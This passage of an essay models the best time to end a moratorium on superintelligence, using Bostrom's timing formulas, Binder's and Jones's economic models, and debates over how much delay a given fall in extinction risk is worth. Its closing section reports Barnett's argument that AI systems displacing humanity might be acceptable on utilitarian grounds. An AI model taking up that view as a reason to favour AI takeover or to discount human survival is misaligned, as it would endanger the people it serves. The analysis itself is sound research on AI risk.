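Perhaps there is no right answer. Landesman calls the trust a dilemma, and Slote argued that in some situations no available choice is rational. On this view, a committee that resumes in year 99 has made a mistake because it could have chosen year 100, but choosing year 100 would also be a mistake.

Choosing year 99 instead of year 100 loses about 0.0001, while never resuming loses everything. The critic can show that any particular date is too early, but the same objection applies to the critic's own date. Because it applies equally to every date, it gives the committee no reason to prefer an endless moratorium, even if the dilemma is real.

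Bartha and colleagues draw a more general conclusion about what philosophers call money pumps. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they had at first, only poorer. Many philosophers take this as proof that such circular preferences are irrational. But people in puzzles like Satan's Apple can be exploited in a similar way, and nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences. Suppose a trader charges our committee for each extension of the moratorium, and the fee is always half of what the extra year adds. Each extension looks worth buying, and the fees never add up to more than 0.25. But a committee that keeps buying ends up with −0.25, when it could have had 0.5 by resuming in year 1. Bartha and colleagues consider several possible solutions, including binding, and conclude that if these fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.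 In that case, the fact that someone can lead you to ruin through a series of attractive steps wouldn't show that your preferences are irrational.

### What a small yearly danger changes

So far, waiting has carried no risk in this example. Now suppose that each year of the moratorium there is a 2% chance of losing everything, perhaps because a war destroys the laboratories or somebody careless breaks the agreement and causes the disaster. If the committee plans to resume in year n, it has a 0.98^n chance of getting that far. The expected value of the plan is that chance multiplied by n/(n + 1).

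| Year of resumption | Value if nothing goes wrong | Chance that nothing has gone wrong | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.980 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.941 | 0.706 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.886 | 0.7593 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.868 | 0.7596 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.851 | 0.756 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.668 | 0.636 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.133 | 0.131 |

Year 7 is best, but only slightly better than year 6. Waiting one more year after year n multiplies the expected value by 0.98 × (n + 1)²/(n(n + 2)), which is greater than 1 up to n = 6 and less than 1 from n = 7 on.

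There had to be a best year. Resuming in year 1 has an expected value of 0.49. The committee has less than a 49% chance of reaching year 36 or any later year, and the value of resuming is always below 1, so resuming in any of those years has an expected value below 0.49. That leaves 35 years to compare, and any finite list of expected values has a largest one.

If the danger is smaller, the best year to end the moratorium comes later, but there still is one. If the yearly chance of losing everything is h, the best year is about 1/√h. That is year 3 at 10% a year, year 31 at 0.1%, and about year 1,000 at one in a million.

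If waiting carries even a slight, constant danger, an upper limit on the value ensures that there is a best end date, because the gains from waiting must shrink until the danger outweighs them. Without a limit, a best date may or may not exist. The first chapter of the same textbook, *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, includes a problem about a burglar who can go on stealing as long as he likes but loses his entire fortune if he is caught. If his average haul stays the same and he has a 2% chance of being caught each time, he should retire once he has about 49 average hauls. At that point, his expected loss from another burglary equals his expected gain.

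The trust is different because its growth is proportional to its size. At 5% growth and a 2% yearly chance of losing everything, each year of waiting multiplies the expected payout by 1.05 × 0.98, or about 1.03, so waiting another year always raises it. After 200 years the expected payout is about 300 times the original sum, but there is a 98% chance that nothing is left. Anyone who would reject this gamble has a reason to doubt that expected payout is the right measure here.

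### When a moratorium would fit the puzzle

A moratorium can have no best end date only if the people deciding have an unlimited horizon. If the technology will be obsolete in thirty years, or if they care only about people alive now, there is a last year that matters, and so there is a best year to end the moratorium. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* applies this reasoning to a fund that doubles every fifty years and could do sixteen times as much good after two centuries. For someone who judges outcomes only by their effect on people who already exist, the larger payout does no good, because everyone alive today will be dead by then.

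For no end date to be best, waiting would also have to carry no risk for as long as it lasted. If the value of resuming research has an upper limit, as a probability of safety does, any constant yearly risk from waiting creates a best date to end the moratorium. A risk that kept shrinking might not, but people would then have to make the moratorium safer every century.

The deciders also must not discount the future, that is, count a benefit for less the later it comes. Discounting by 2% a year changes the table exactly as a 2% yearly danger does, so year 7 is again best. Delay must also have no other drawback. At the laboratory, each year of waiting led to 1,000 deaths, which was enough to make the fifteenth year of waiting a mistake.

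The wine, the trust and the apple are all-or-nothing choices, but a moratorium need not be. Drinking a little of the EverBetter Wine each year leaves less in the bottle. A foundation with $100 million that earns 5% a year above inflation, however, could spend only the earnings and treat 50,000 patients every year indefinitely. Likewise, a committee may be able to permit the safest experiments now and keep the halt on the rest, so that it doesn't have to choose a single date for everything.

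## Calculating a best end date

Real wine gains value quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually stops improving. A merchant who keeps it forgoes the interest on the money from selling it. Around 1900 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell used this example to work out the best time to sell. The merchant should keep the wine while its price grows by a larger percentage each year than money in the bank, and sell when the two rates become equal.

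The German forester Martin Faustmann had studied a harder version of the problem in 1849. Suppose the timber on a plot is worth an amount proportional to the square of its age, so that its value grows about 10% a year at age 20 and 4% a year at age 50. If the interest rate is 4% and the owner has no other use for the land, the best age to fell the trees is 50. An owner who plans to replant should fell them sooner, because each year the old trees stand also delays the next crop and all later ones. If replanting costs almost nothing, the best age is about 40.

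A committee normally lifts a moratorium only once, so its problem is closer to the merchant's. It should wait as long as the value of resuming grows by a larger percentage each year than is lost by waiting. At the laboratory, a year's delay always led to the same 1,000 deaths, but in the models below, the loss grows as the technology becomes safer, because people who die waiting miss more if the launch would probably have gone well.

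### Bostrom's basic model

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* looks for the launch date that would give people alive today the most years of life on average. This is a person-affecting approach, which leaves out people who might be born later.

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left. (Life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 worldwide, and the median age is a little over 30.) He turns this into a constant hazard rate, m0, of 1/40, so 2.5% of people die each year. In his model, a successful launch of superintelligence would lead to medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. This lower rate, m1, is 1/1,400 a year, or a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone at once.

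If the only options were to launch today or never, launching would give people longer lives on average as long as its chance of success, multiplied by the 1,400 years people could expect to live after a successful launch, exceeded the 40 years they could expect without one. That holds for any catastrophe probability below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

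The timing model adds two quantities. The catastrophe probability today is p0, and safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. If that fraction is 10%, the continuous rate of decay, r, is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the risk after t years is p0 × e^(−r·t). If the launch happens after t years, the average person alive today can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

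years. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

Suppose the initial risk, p0, is 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. At first the risk falls at a rate of about 5.3 percentage points a year, which is worth about 74 years of life per person. People also gain the year they live while waiting. But 2.5% of them die during that year and miss a launch that would have given them 700 years on average, a loss of 17.5 years when spread over everyone. Waiting is worthwhile at this stage because the gain of about 75 years exceeds that loss.

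As the risk falls, each year of waiting removes less of it, and the people who die waiting miss a launch that is more likely to go well. The yearly gain from waiting equals the yearly loss after 9.4 years, when each is about 28.5 years of life. Launching then gives a life expectancy of about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching today.

Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a general formula for the best launch time:

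t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. If p0 is 20% and safety progress is again 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months. Waiting that long raises life expectancy only slightly, from 1,120 years to just under 1,121.

### Everyone launches at the same risk

At the best launch time, the remaining risk is (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). The starting risk, p0, doesn't appear in this expression. With 10% progress a year it comes to about 19%, so a committee that starts at 80% waits 13.8 years, one that starts at 50% waits 9.4 years, and both launch at 19%. (A committee that starts below 19% launches at once.)

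This makes some disagreements easier to settle. Two people who differ about today's risk will pick different dates, but if they agree about everything else in the model, they should both accept launching when the risk has fallen to 19%. They would still need a way to measure the risk. Anyone who finds 19% far too high must disagree with something else in the model, such as the value it puts on delay.

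A committee that repeats the calculation a year later will get a shorter wait, because the risk has fallen in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50%, the formula gives a wait of 9.4 years. After a year, the people then alive again have 40 years left on average, but the risk is down to 45% and the formula gives 8.4 years, so the launch date doesn't move. This answers a reader's worry, raised in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that a committee would get the same wait every time and never launch. Real committees may still keep postponing for other reasons.

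### Why slow and fast progress both shorten the wait

Here is a selection of the best waits in the basic model, with the launch risk from the formula added.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% | Start at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | now | now | now | now | now | never |
| 1% | 69% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
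| 10% | 19% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, apparently because of a copying error. A reader who recalculated it got about 31.4, as the formula does.)

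When progress is fast, people wait for a much safer launch, but the wait is short. If the risk halves every year, it soon reaches 3.4%.

Slow progress also shortens the best wait, because waiting then removes too little risk to make up for the deaths in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% of its current level each year, a year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk, while 2.5% of people die. People do better on average by accepting the 50% risk immediately. In the basic model, this holds for a 50% starting risk whenever progress is slower than about 2.3% a year. From the same starting risk, the best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when progress is 7% or 8% a year.

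Never launching is the best choice only when the risk is above 97% and nothing can lower it. At a 99% risk, launching gives people an average of 14 more years of life, compared with 40 without it. In theory, even very slow progress in lowering the risk makes it better to launch eventually. If a 99% risk falls by 0.1% of its current value each year, the best wait is 58 years, by which time more than three-quarters of the people in the calculation would have died.

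### Discounting, better lives and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. At a 3% yearly discount rate, the 1,400-year life counts as about 33 years, and the ordinary 40-year life as about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never choice then falls from 97% to 44%, and the best waiting times get longer.

Bostrom next supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which makes people more impatient. Finally, he adds risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails, even with a small bonus, though it wouldn't shorten their lives on average. He models this by raising total discounted, quality-adjusted years of life to the power 0.74, a typical figure in health economics studies. Doubling a life then makes it only about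 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would want at least a 60% chance of heads.

These are the best waits when safety progress is 10% a year, with each row keeping the changes from the row above.

| Assumptions | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
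| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The changes partly cancel out. With all of them included, the risk at launch is again around 20%, though it now depends slightly on the initial risk.

A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best wait, depending on how much life would improve after the launch. With a starting risk of 50% and no improvement in the quality of life, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years, because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people also want the better years sooner.

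Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people with a 3% discount rate would still want to wait until the risk of failure fell to about 34%, which takes 3.6 years if it starts at 50%. The better the future, the more they care about reaching it, and a failed launch would prevent that just as an early death would.

The results vary much more between versions of the model when progress is slow. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best plan is to launch now in the basic model, in 29 years with discounting, now again with the better quality of life, and in 4.4 years with risk aversion. Some of the longest waits make little sense as plans. With discounting alone, a 99% risk that falls by 0.1% of itself each year gives a wait of 825 years, by which time the model's death rate would have left about nine of today's eight billion people alive.

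### Pausing once the system exists

In the basic model, people could launch superintelligence today, and safety work always goes at the same pace. Bostrom drops both assumptions in his multiphase model. In Phase 1, nobody can build the system yet. In Phase 2, the system exists but nobody has deployed it. Bostrom expects the "safety windfall" described earlier to come at the start of this phase, when researchers can study the actual system.

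In the four scenarios below, risk falls by 5% a year during Phase 1. Once the system exists, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about 3.6 months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate a pattern and didn't measure them. The table gives the best length for a pause after the system exists, assuming the discounting, better quality of life and risk aversion described above. The starting risk is today's, before Phase 1.

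| Years until the system exists | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

The same few numbers recur because progress slows abruptly at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. A pause that is worthwhile just before one of these points often stops being worthwhile just after it.

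When the risk starts at 50% or 80%, these pauses are shorter than the waits in the basic model with 10% progress a year, but the launches aren't necessarily safer. If the system exists today and the risk starts at 50%, a pause of 1.3 years cuts the risk to about 26%. The pause ends there because the next five years of work would remove too little risk to justify the deaths during that time. The fast early progress therefore won't reassure people who find a 26% risk intolerable.

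Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1. Suppose the system is ten years away and the risk today is 50%. The best plan is then to build it at once, if possible, and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. Skipping ten years of slow safety work means the risk at launch is about 26% instead of 16%, but it also avoids ten years of deaths from other causes before the launch. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If his rates are roughly right, halting development before the system exists is a poor use of a moratorium, at least for people alive today. The case for hurrying would be much weaker if researchers could learn nearly as much from less capable systems.

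### Waiting while humanity is at risk

Damon Binder's 2021 model of superintelligence, described earlier, leads to Wicksell's rule for the wine, but the chance of a safe launch replaces the price and the yearly risk of extinction from other causes replaces the interest rate. Bostrom describes the model as a trade-off between "state" risk, which builds up as long as the world stays as it is, and "transition" risk, which comes all at once with the launch.

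If the launch risk falls as it does in Bostrom's basic model, and h is the yearly extinction risk from other causes, Binder's rule is to launch when the launch risk has fallen to h/(h + r). This is Bostrom's expression with m1 set to zero and h in place of m0. The two models are mathematically almost identical, but Bostrom's includes the deaths of individuals each year, while Binder's includes only the risk of extinction.

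That difference greatly changes the best wait. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress a year, the best wait is 9.4 years in Bostrom's model. In Binder's, it is about 17 years if the other extinction risks total 1% a year, and about 38 years if they total 0.1%. In the last case, the launch risk is below 1% by the end of the wait.

### Objections to counting only existing people

Much of the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was about this choice. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that even existing people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and the survival of the world. Bostrom replied that the paper covers only one moral view, which he wouldn't endorse as the whole truth but which may be part of it. He agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but said that concern for ageing parents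 favours an earlier one. He conceded that a wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis, which he had set aside.

Another reader objected that the choice of view settles the answer in advance, and that by the same reasoning earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. This is nearly right in the simplest model, where a medieval king with 40 years left should have staked his kingdom on any elixir with better than a 1 in 35 chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. Discounting and risk aversion make the gamble less attractive, but the calculation still leaves out the king's descendants.

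A third reader calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety work that cuts it by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect to live about 1,008 years, and the probability of catastrophe at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. In every case in Bostrom's first timing table, the same sacrifice would allow at least four more years of waiting, though the extra years would achieve nothing where safety work makes no progress. This seems to me a more damaging objection than the one about the medieval king, because even a small departure from Bostrom's view turns several of the immediate launches into waits of years.

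The same reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the catastrophe probability can stand for the expected fraction of people who die. If so, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the survivors living for 1,400 years. The reader argued that most people would find the second option monstrous, and that anyone who cares about future generations should think the first is even worse, because it may leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, even when the expected deaths are equal.

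### Objections to the inputs

Several readers found the 1,400 years arbitrary, and one claimed that using a million or a billion years instead would have led to an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, but said the claim fails in his later models, which include discounting and risk aversion. It also fails in the basic model. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress a year, raising 1,400 years to a billion shortens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. The wait would change more if medicine were much less successful, rising to 19.5 years if people lived only 60 years after the launch.

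The model's hazard rate before launch, 2.5% a year, exaggerates how many people die during a short wait. At that rate, 200 million of eight billion people would die each year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. People have about 40 years left on average because most of them are fairly young and will die at a higher rate later, whereas the model spreads those deaths evenly from the start. If the death rate among people alive today had reached 1.2% a year by launch, the best wait starting from a 50% risk would be about sixteen years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be just under 10%.

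Other readers argued that superintelligence isn't the only hope of a longer life. Bostrom notes that if medicine were to cut deaths from ageing by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. In the multiphase model, if the system exists today and the risk is 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years. It rises to 18 years if the death rate drops to 1/1,400 as soon as the pause begins, and to almost 34 if the discount rate is also halved to 1.5%. One reader complained that Bostrom shows what such a breakthrough would do but doesn't estimate how likely it is, although he models the pace of safety work in great detail. The complaint is fair, and it matters most for longer waits, which leave more time for a breakthrough.

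Readers also suggested preserving people's bodies or brains at death so that later technology might revive them. Bostrom accepted that this would lengthen the best wait if it worked and people used it, but pointed out that few people have signed up, even though existing methods might already be good enough.

In this model, Bostrom also assumes that death is the worst outcome of a launch and that everyone would share in the benefits. One reader feared that the people who control a superintelligence would keep everybody else in permanent servitude. The formula can account for this. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, its risk would count double, and the best wait, starting from a 50% risk, would rise from 9.4 years to about 16. Another reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the longer lives. Average life expectancy would then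 rise by about four and a half hours, too little for anyone to risk a catastrophe.

### If safety progress has a different shape

Bostrom advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers. But any end date set with the models depends on an estimate of how fast the risk will fall, and the basic model assumes that steady work can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose no research can remove 10 percentage points of the risk, perhaps because nobody can rule out a certain kind of mistake before the launch. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the removable part each year, the best wait falls from 9.4 years to 8.3, and the risk at launch rises from 19% to 27%. A person who cared mainly about humanity's survival might reasonably reject the earlier launch and look for a different technology or a way to live without this one.

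The estimated rate at which the risk falls might also be wrong. Suppose a committee starts with a 50% risk, expects it to fall by 10% of its current level each year, and fixes a launch date 9.4 years away. Keeping to that date lowers life expectancy by roughly a century if the true rate is either 1% or 50%. At 1%, the risk is still about 46% when the date arrives, and life expectancy is 612 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. At 50%, the risk is below 1% in six years, but the committee keeps waiting, and life expectancy is 1,115 years, compared with 1,231 for a launch after 3.9 years.

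## How much delay a reduction in risk is worth

Nick Bostrom has worked out how much delay a safer launch is worth under two moral views. The basic model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today. In that model, a committee facing a 50% risk should wait another year if that would lower the risk by at least 1.2 percentage points. *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper, counts everyone who might ever live, and a reduction of less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point is enough to justify a year's delay. The first threshold is more than ten million times the second. Better estimates of how fast safety work goes can't close a gap of that size, because most of it comes from a disagreement about whose lives count.

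### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* takes the impersonal view, which counts possible future people as well as people who already exist. Bostrom begins with an argument that seems to favor haste. If ten billion people could live around each of the roughly 10^13 stars in our region of the universe, humanity forgoes an enormous number of good lives each year it delays settling there. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, might conclude that nothing matters more than faster technology.

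Bostrom concludes the opposite, that lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe (one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He reasons that galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically speed up or slow down technology only by years or decades. Such a delay would lose a tiny fraction of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it.

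The figure follows from assuming that humanity's future could last a billion years, that every year of it would be equally good, and that it would end at a time fixed by nature. Each year of delay then loses a billionth of that future's value. Lowering the risk by one percentage point gains a hundredth of the value on average, which is as much as 10 million years of delay would lose.

The number of people cancels out, because a larger population makes the delay and the catastrophe worse in the same proportion. Population matters only for outweighing the interests of people alive today, and a population living only on Earth would be large enough to do that. Suppose ten billion people at a time lived on Earth for a billion years, each for a century, and every year of delay removed a year of that future and also led to the 62 million deaths a year in Bostrom's later paper. Reducing the risk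 by one percentage point would still be worth about six million years of delay.

The argument assumes that the future will be very long and that waiting is safe. If humanity had only 10,000 years left whatever it did, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a century's delay. If each year of waiting carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the same reduction would justify waiting about 10,000 years, but at 0.1% a year it would justify only ten. So someone could accept all of Bostrom's ethics and still want a short moratorium.

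### Rates between the extremes

Much of the recent argument about pausing AI concerns rates between Bostrom's two. In an online debate, a man who described himself as mostly a longtermist (someone who gives great weight to the distant future) proposed a rate of a tenth of a percentage point of risk reduction for a year's delay. His opponent, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, suggested that the common-sense rate is closer to one percentage point.

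The table shows what each exchange rate implies if the risk starts at 20%. The ceiling is the starting risk divided by the exchange rate. The last two columns show the results if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Smallest yearly fall in risk worth waiting for | Who defends it | Ceiling on waiting | Years worth waiting if risk falls by a tenth a year | Risk at the end |
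|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Barnett, as the common-sense view | 20 years | 7 | 9.6% |
| 0.1 points | Barnett's opponent | 200 years | 29 | 0.9% |
| 0.0000001 points | Bostrom in 2003, on the impersonal view | 200 million years | 160 | about 1 in 100 million |

The ceilings differ by a factor of ten million, but the waits in the fourth column differ by a factor of only 23, because after a century and a half there is almost no risk left to remove. The choice between the first two rates still matters a lot to anyone over fifty.

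Barnett infers his rate from how people behave. They spend far more on health care and medical research than on preventing human extinction. Governments run up debts and people have fewer children, which he takes as signs that society cares mostly about those already alive. His opponent replied that, by the same test, people hardly care about ageing, since research on it gets very little money. Barnett answered that a large share of ordinary medicine goes to keeping older people alive, and his opponent partly conceded. Behaviour is weak evidence here because nobody has offered the public a year of faster medical progress in exchange for a stated chance of extinction.

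The tenth of a point that Barnett's opponent requires for a year's delay reflects his fear that the pause would go wrong more than a moral judgement. He included the danger that a war or some other shock during the wait would leave AI in less careful hands. If deaths were the only harm from delay, he would accept a year's wait for a reduction of just 0.002 points, which raises the ceiling from 200 years to 10,000.

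The two also disagree about the facts. Barnett doubts that delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, whereas his opponent thinks a well-timed five-year pause could halve it. Halving a 20% risk over five years removes an average of two percentage points a year, which justifies the pause at either man's rate. If the five years removed only a thousandth of a percentage point, neither rate would justify it. So for a short pause, estimating the safety progress can be enough to decide the question without choosing between the two rates.

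A third participant objected to the one-point rate. He argued that people who would slow down only if each year of delay cut the risk by more than one percentage point will, if they are consistent, probably cause human extinction within a century. The arithmetic is right for someone who accepts a 1% chance of extinction every year in return for faster progress, because the cumulative chance passes 50% in the 69th year and reaches 63% after a hundred years.

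However, the exchange rate applies only to postponing one launch, and a committee would stop using it once that launch happens. Another participant pointed out that if superintelligence arrives safely, there may be no further gambles of this kind. The total risk from the launch can't exceed the risk on launch day, which is 9.6% in the first row of the table. The objection is much stronger against someone who would apply the same rate to a series of dangerous technologies. Humanity would have little more than one chance in three of surviving ten launches at 9.6% each.

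### The old, the poor and the young

On the person-affecting view, the people a moratorium harms are those who die before it ends. They are mostly old or sick, so the best date for the average person is a compromise between people who want very different dates.

Bostrom's timing formula gives a rough idea of how much the best delay differs between people. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the average person, with 40 years left, should want to wait 9.4 years. An 80-year-old with eight years left should want the launch today, and would accept any risk up to 54%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country is in almost the opposite position. This person already has the low death rate that a successful launch would bring, so they give up very little by waiting for the first few years, and they would lose about sixty years of life if the launch failed.

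Bostrom argues that fairness is a reason to choose an earlier date. Many ethicists are prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone badly off. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and the sick are also less able to wait for better odds. Giving their interests extra weight therefore makes the best date earlier. Poor countries have younger populations, but people there also die younger, and Bostrom cites demographic work according to which the average person there has slightly fewer years left than the average person in a rich country.

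This argument depends on who counts as badly off. An 80-year-old has few years left but has already lived eighty, whereas a child who dies in a failed launch has lived very few. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On that view, the young have the stronger claim and would lose the most from a failed launch, so the best launch date is considerably later.

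He rejects the full cup because he thinks it confuses age with frailty. Extra years in pain and loneliness may be worth little, but the technology would also restore health. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living. But the researchers asked patients to trade their own time against their own health, so we can't learn from the study how an old person's claim to more life compares with a child's.

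The prioritarian argument also leaves out people who are not yet born. About 1.3 billion people will be born in the next ten years, and a launch that failed at the end of that time would kill them too. Counting them requires no concern for remote generations, since they would be alive on the day of the launch. They would be children with most of their lives ahead of them, so including them is a reason to wait longer. The committee cannot consult them now, but it will hear a good deal from people with little time left.

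### What wealth and longer lives are worth

So far the benefit of ending the moratorium has been longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts instead with economic growth, and asks how much risk of extinction people should accept to make it faster. His answer depends mostly on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume.

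In his first model, society can leave a powerful AI switched on for as long as it likes. While it runs, consumption grows by g = 10% a year and there is a δ = 1% yearly chance that everyone dies. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should keep the AI running until

v = g/δ,

which is 10 here. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v starts at roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because money then matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

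If γ is 1, v rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before it reaches 10. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, people need to become only 57% richer, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with δ at 2%, then g/δ is only 5, and society should never switch the AI on because v is already 6. Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. The model also implies that poor people should accept bigger gambles than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

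His second model is closer to the decision about a moratorium. The AI brings a single risk of extinction on the day of its launch, followed by growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. It may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking if the only alternative is to do without AI forever. He doesn't give exchange rates, but his model implies them, and the table adds them for a launch that is already nearly safe. (At a higher launch risk, they are lower.)

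| Curvature (γ) | Highest risk worth taking for growth alone | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay | Highest risk if lives also double in length | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 0.7 points | 57% | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.2 points | 29% | 0.7 points |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.1 points | 26.5% | 0.6 points |

These rates run from about 0.1 to 1.1 points, almost exactly the range Barnett and his opponent argued over. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly wealth, and who thinks extra wealth soon loses its value, has a reason to accept the lower rate even if they don't care about distant generations. The higher rate makes sense for someone who expects AI to defeat disease. Jones explains that longer lives and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", so longer lives don't lose their value the way money does.

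If γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth raises the highest acceptable risk only a little. An AI that delivered infinite consumption at once would raise it from 4.9% to 7.1% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 2.6% when γ is 3.

In this model, a lower discount rate, which gives more weight to the future, makes people more cautious if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, a lower discount rate can raise the highest acceptable risk above 90%. Jones assumes that births stay at the same rate, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever, and his planner counts every extra person. In a simpler case with a stable population and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

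That 50% limit applies to a choice between now and never. A planner who could also wait would lose only a negligible share of an endless future by waiting. The planner can therefore accept a very high risk rather than give up a technology for good, and still be willing to wait centuries for a small improvement in safety.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) weighs the trade-off using the value that governments already place on a life. American policymakers use a figure of around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's income per head. By that measure, a year's delay that lowered the risk by one percentage point would be worthwhile unless AI was going to benefit the average person by more than $100,000 in that year.

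Jones leaves out safety work during a delay, and his first model has no growth without AI. Tom Houlden (2024) adds both in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary and extension for non-economists. If the economy grows by 2% a year without AI, society has less reason to gamble on AI. With utility close to the γ = 1 case and a yearly risk of 1%, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

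Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the AI's yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with growth of 30% a year once the AI is running. In most cases, the pause does slightly more harm than good because it delays the benefits. It helps only when extra wealth keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In those cases, the gain can reach 3.27% of the value of the whole future, while the losses in the other cases are around 0.4%.

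He also calculated the best length for a pause and found that it was zero in many cases. In August 2025 he reported that his code had mistakenly settled on dates that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. In the corrected results, pausing is best for some settings. The same mistake arose with the laboratory's five-year test chamber, where looking only at the next step made waiting seem pointless.

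### Whether the impersonal case needs humans

The impersonal view supports long delays because extinction would destroy almost everything of value in the future. Barnett argues that this is true of an asteroid, which would leave nobody behind, but perhaps not of AI, because AI systems that displaced humanity might build their own civilisation across the galaxies. If those systems were conscious and their lives went well, a strict utilitarian should count their well-being like anyone else's. Barnett therefore says that people who want to delay AI really value the survival of the human species, which is not a utilitarian premise.

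He agrees that human extinction would be terrible for the people who died in it. But he thinks that once we set aside the distant future, the remaining question is whether people alive today should risk an AI takeover to get better medicine. He considers acceleration the more pragmatic choice for those who put the risk of extinction below about 15%.

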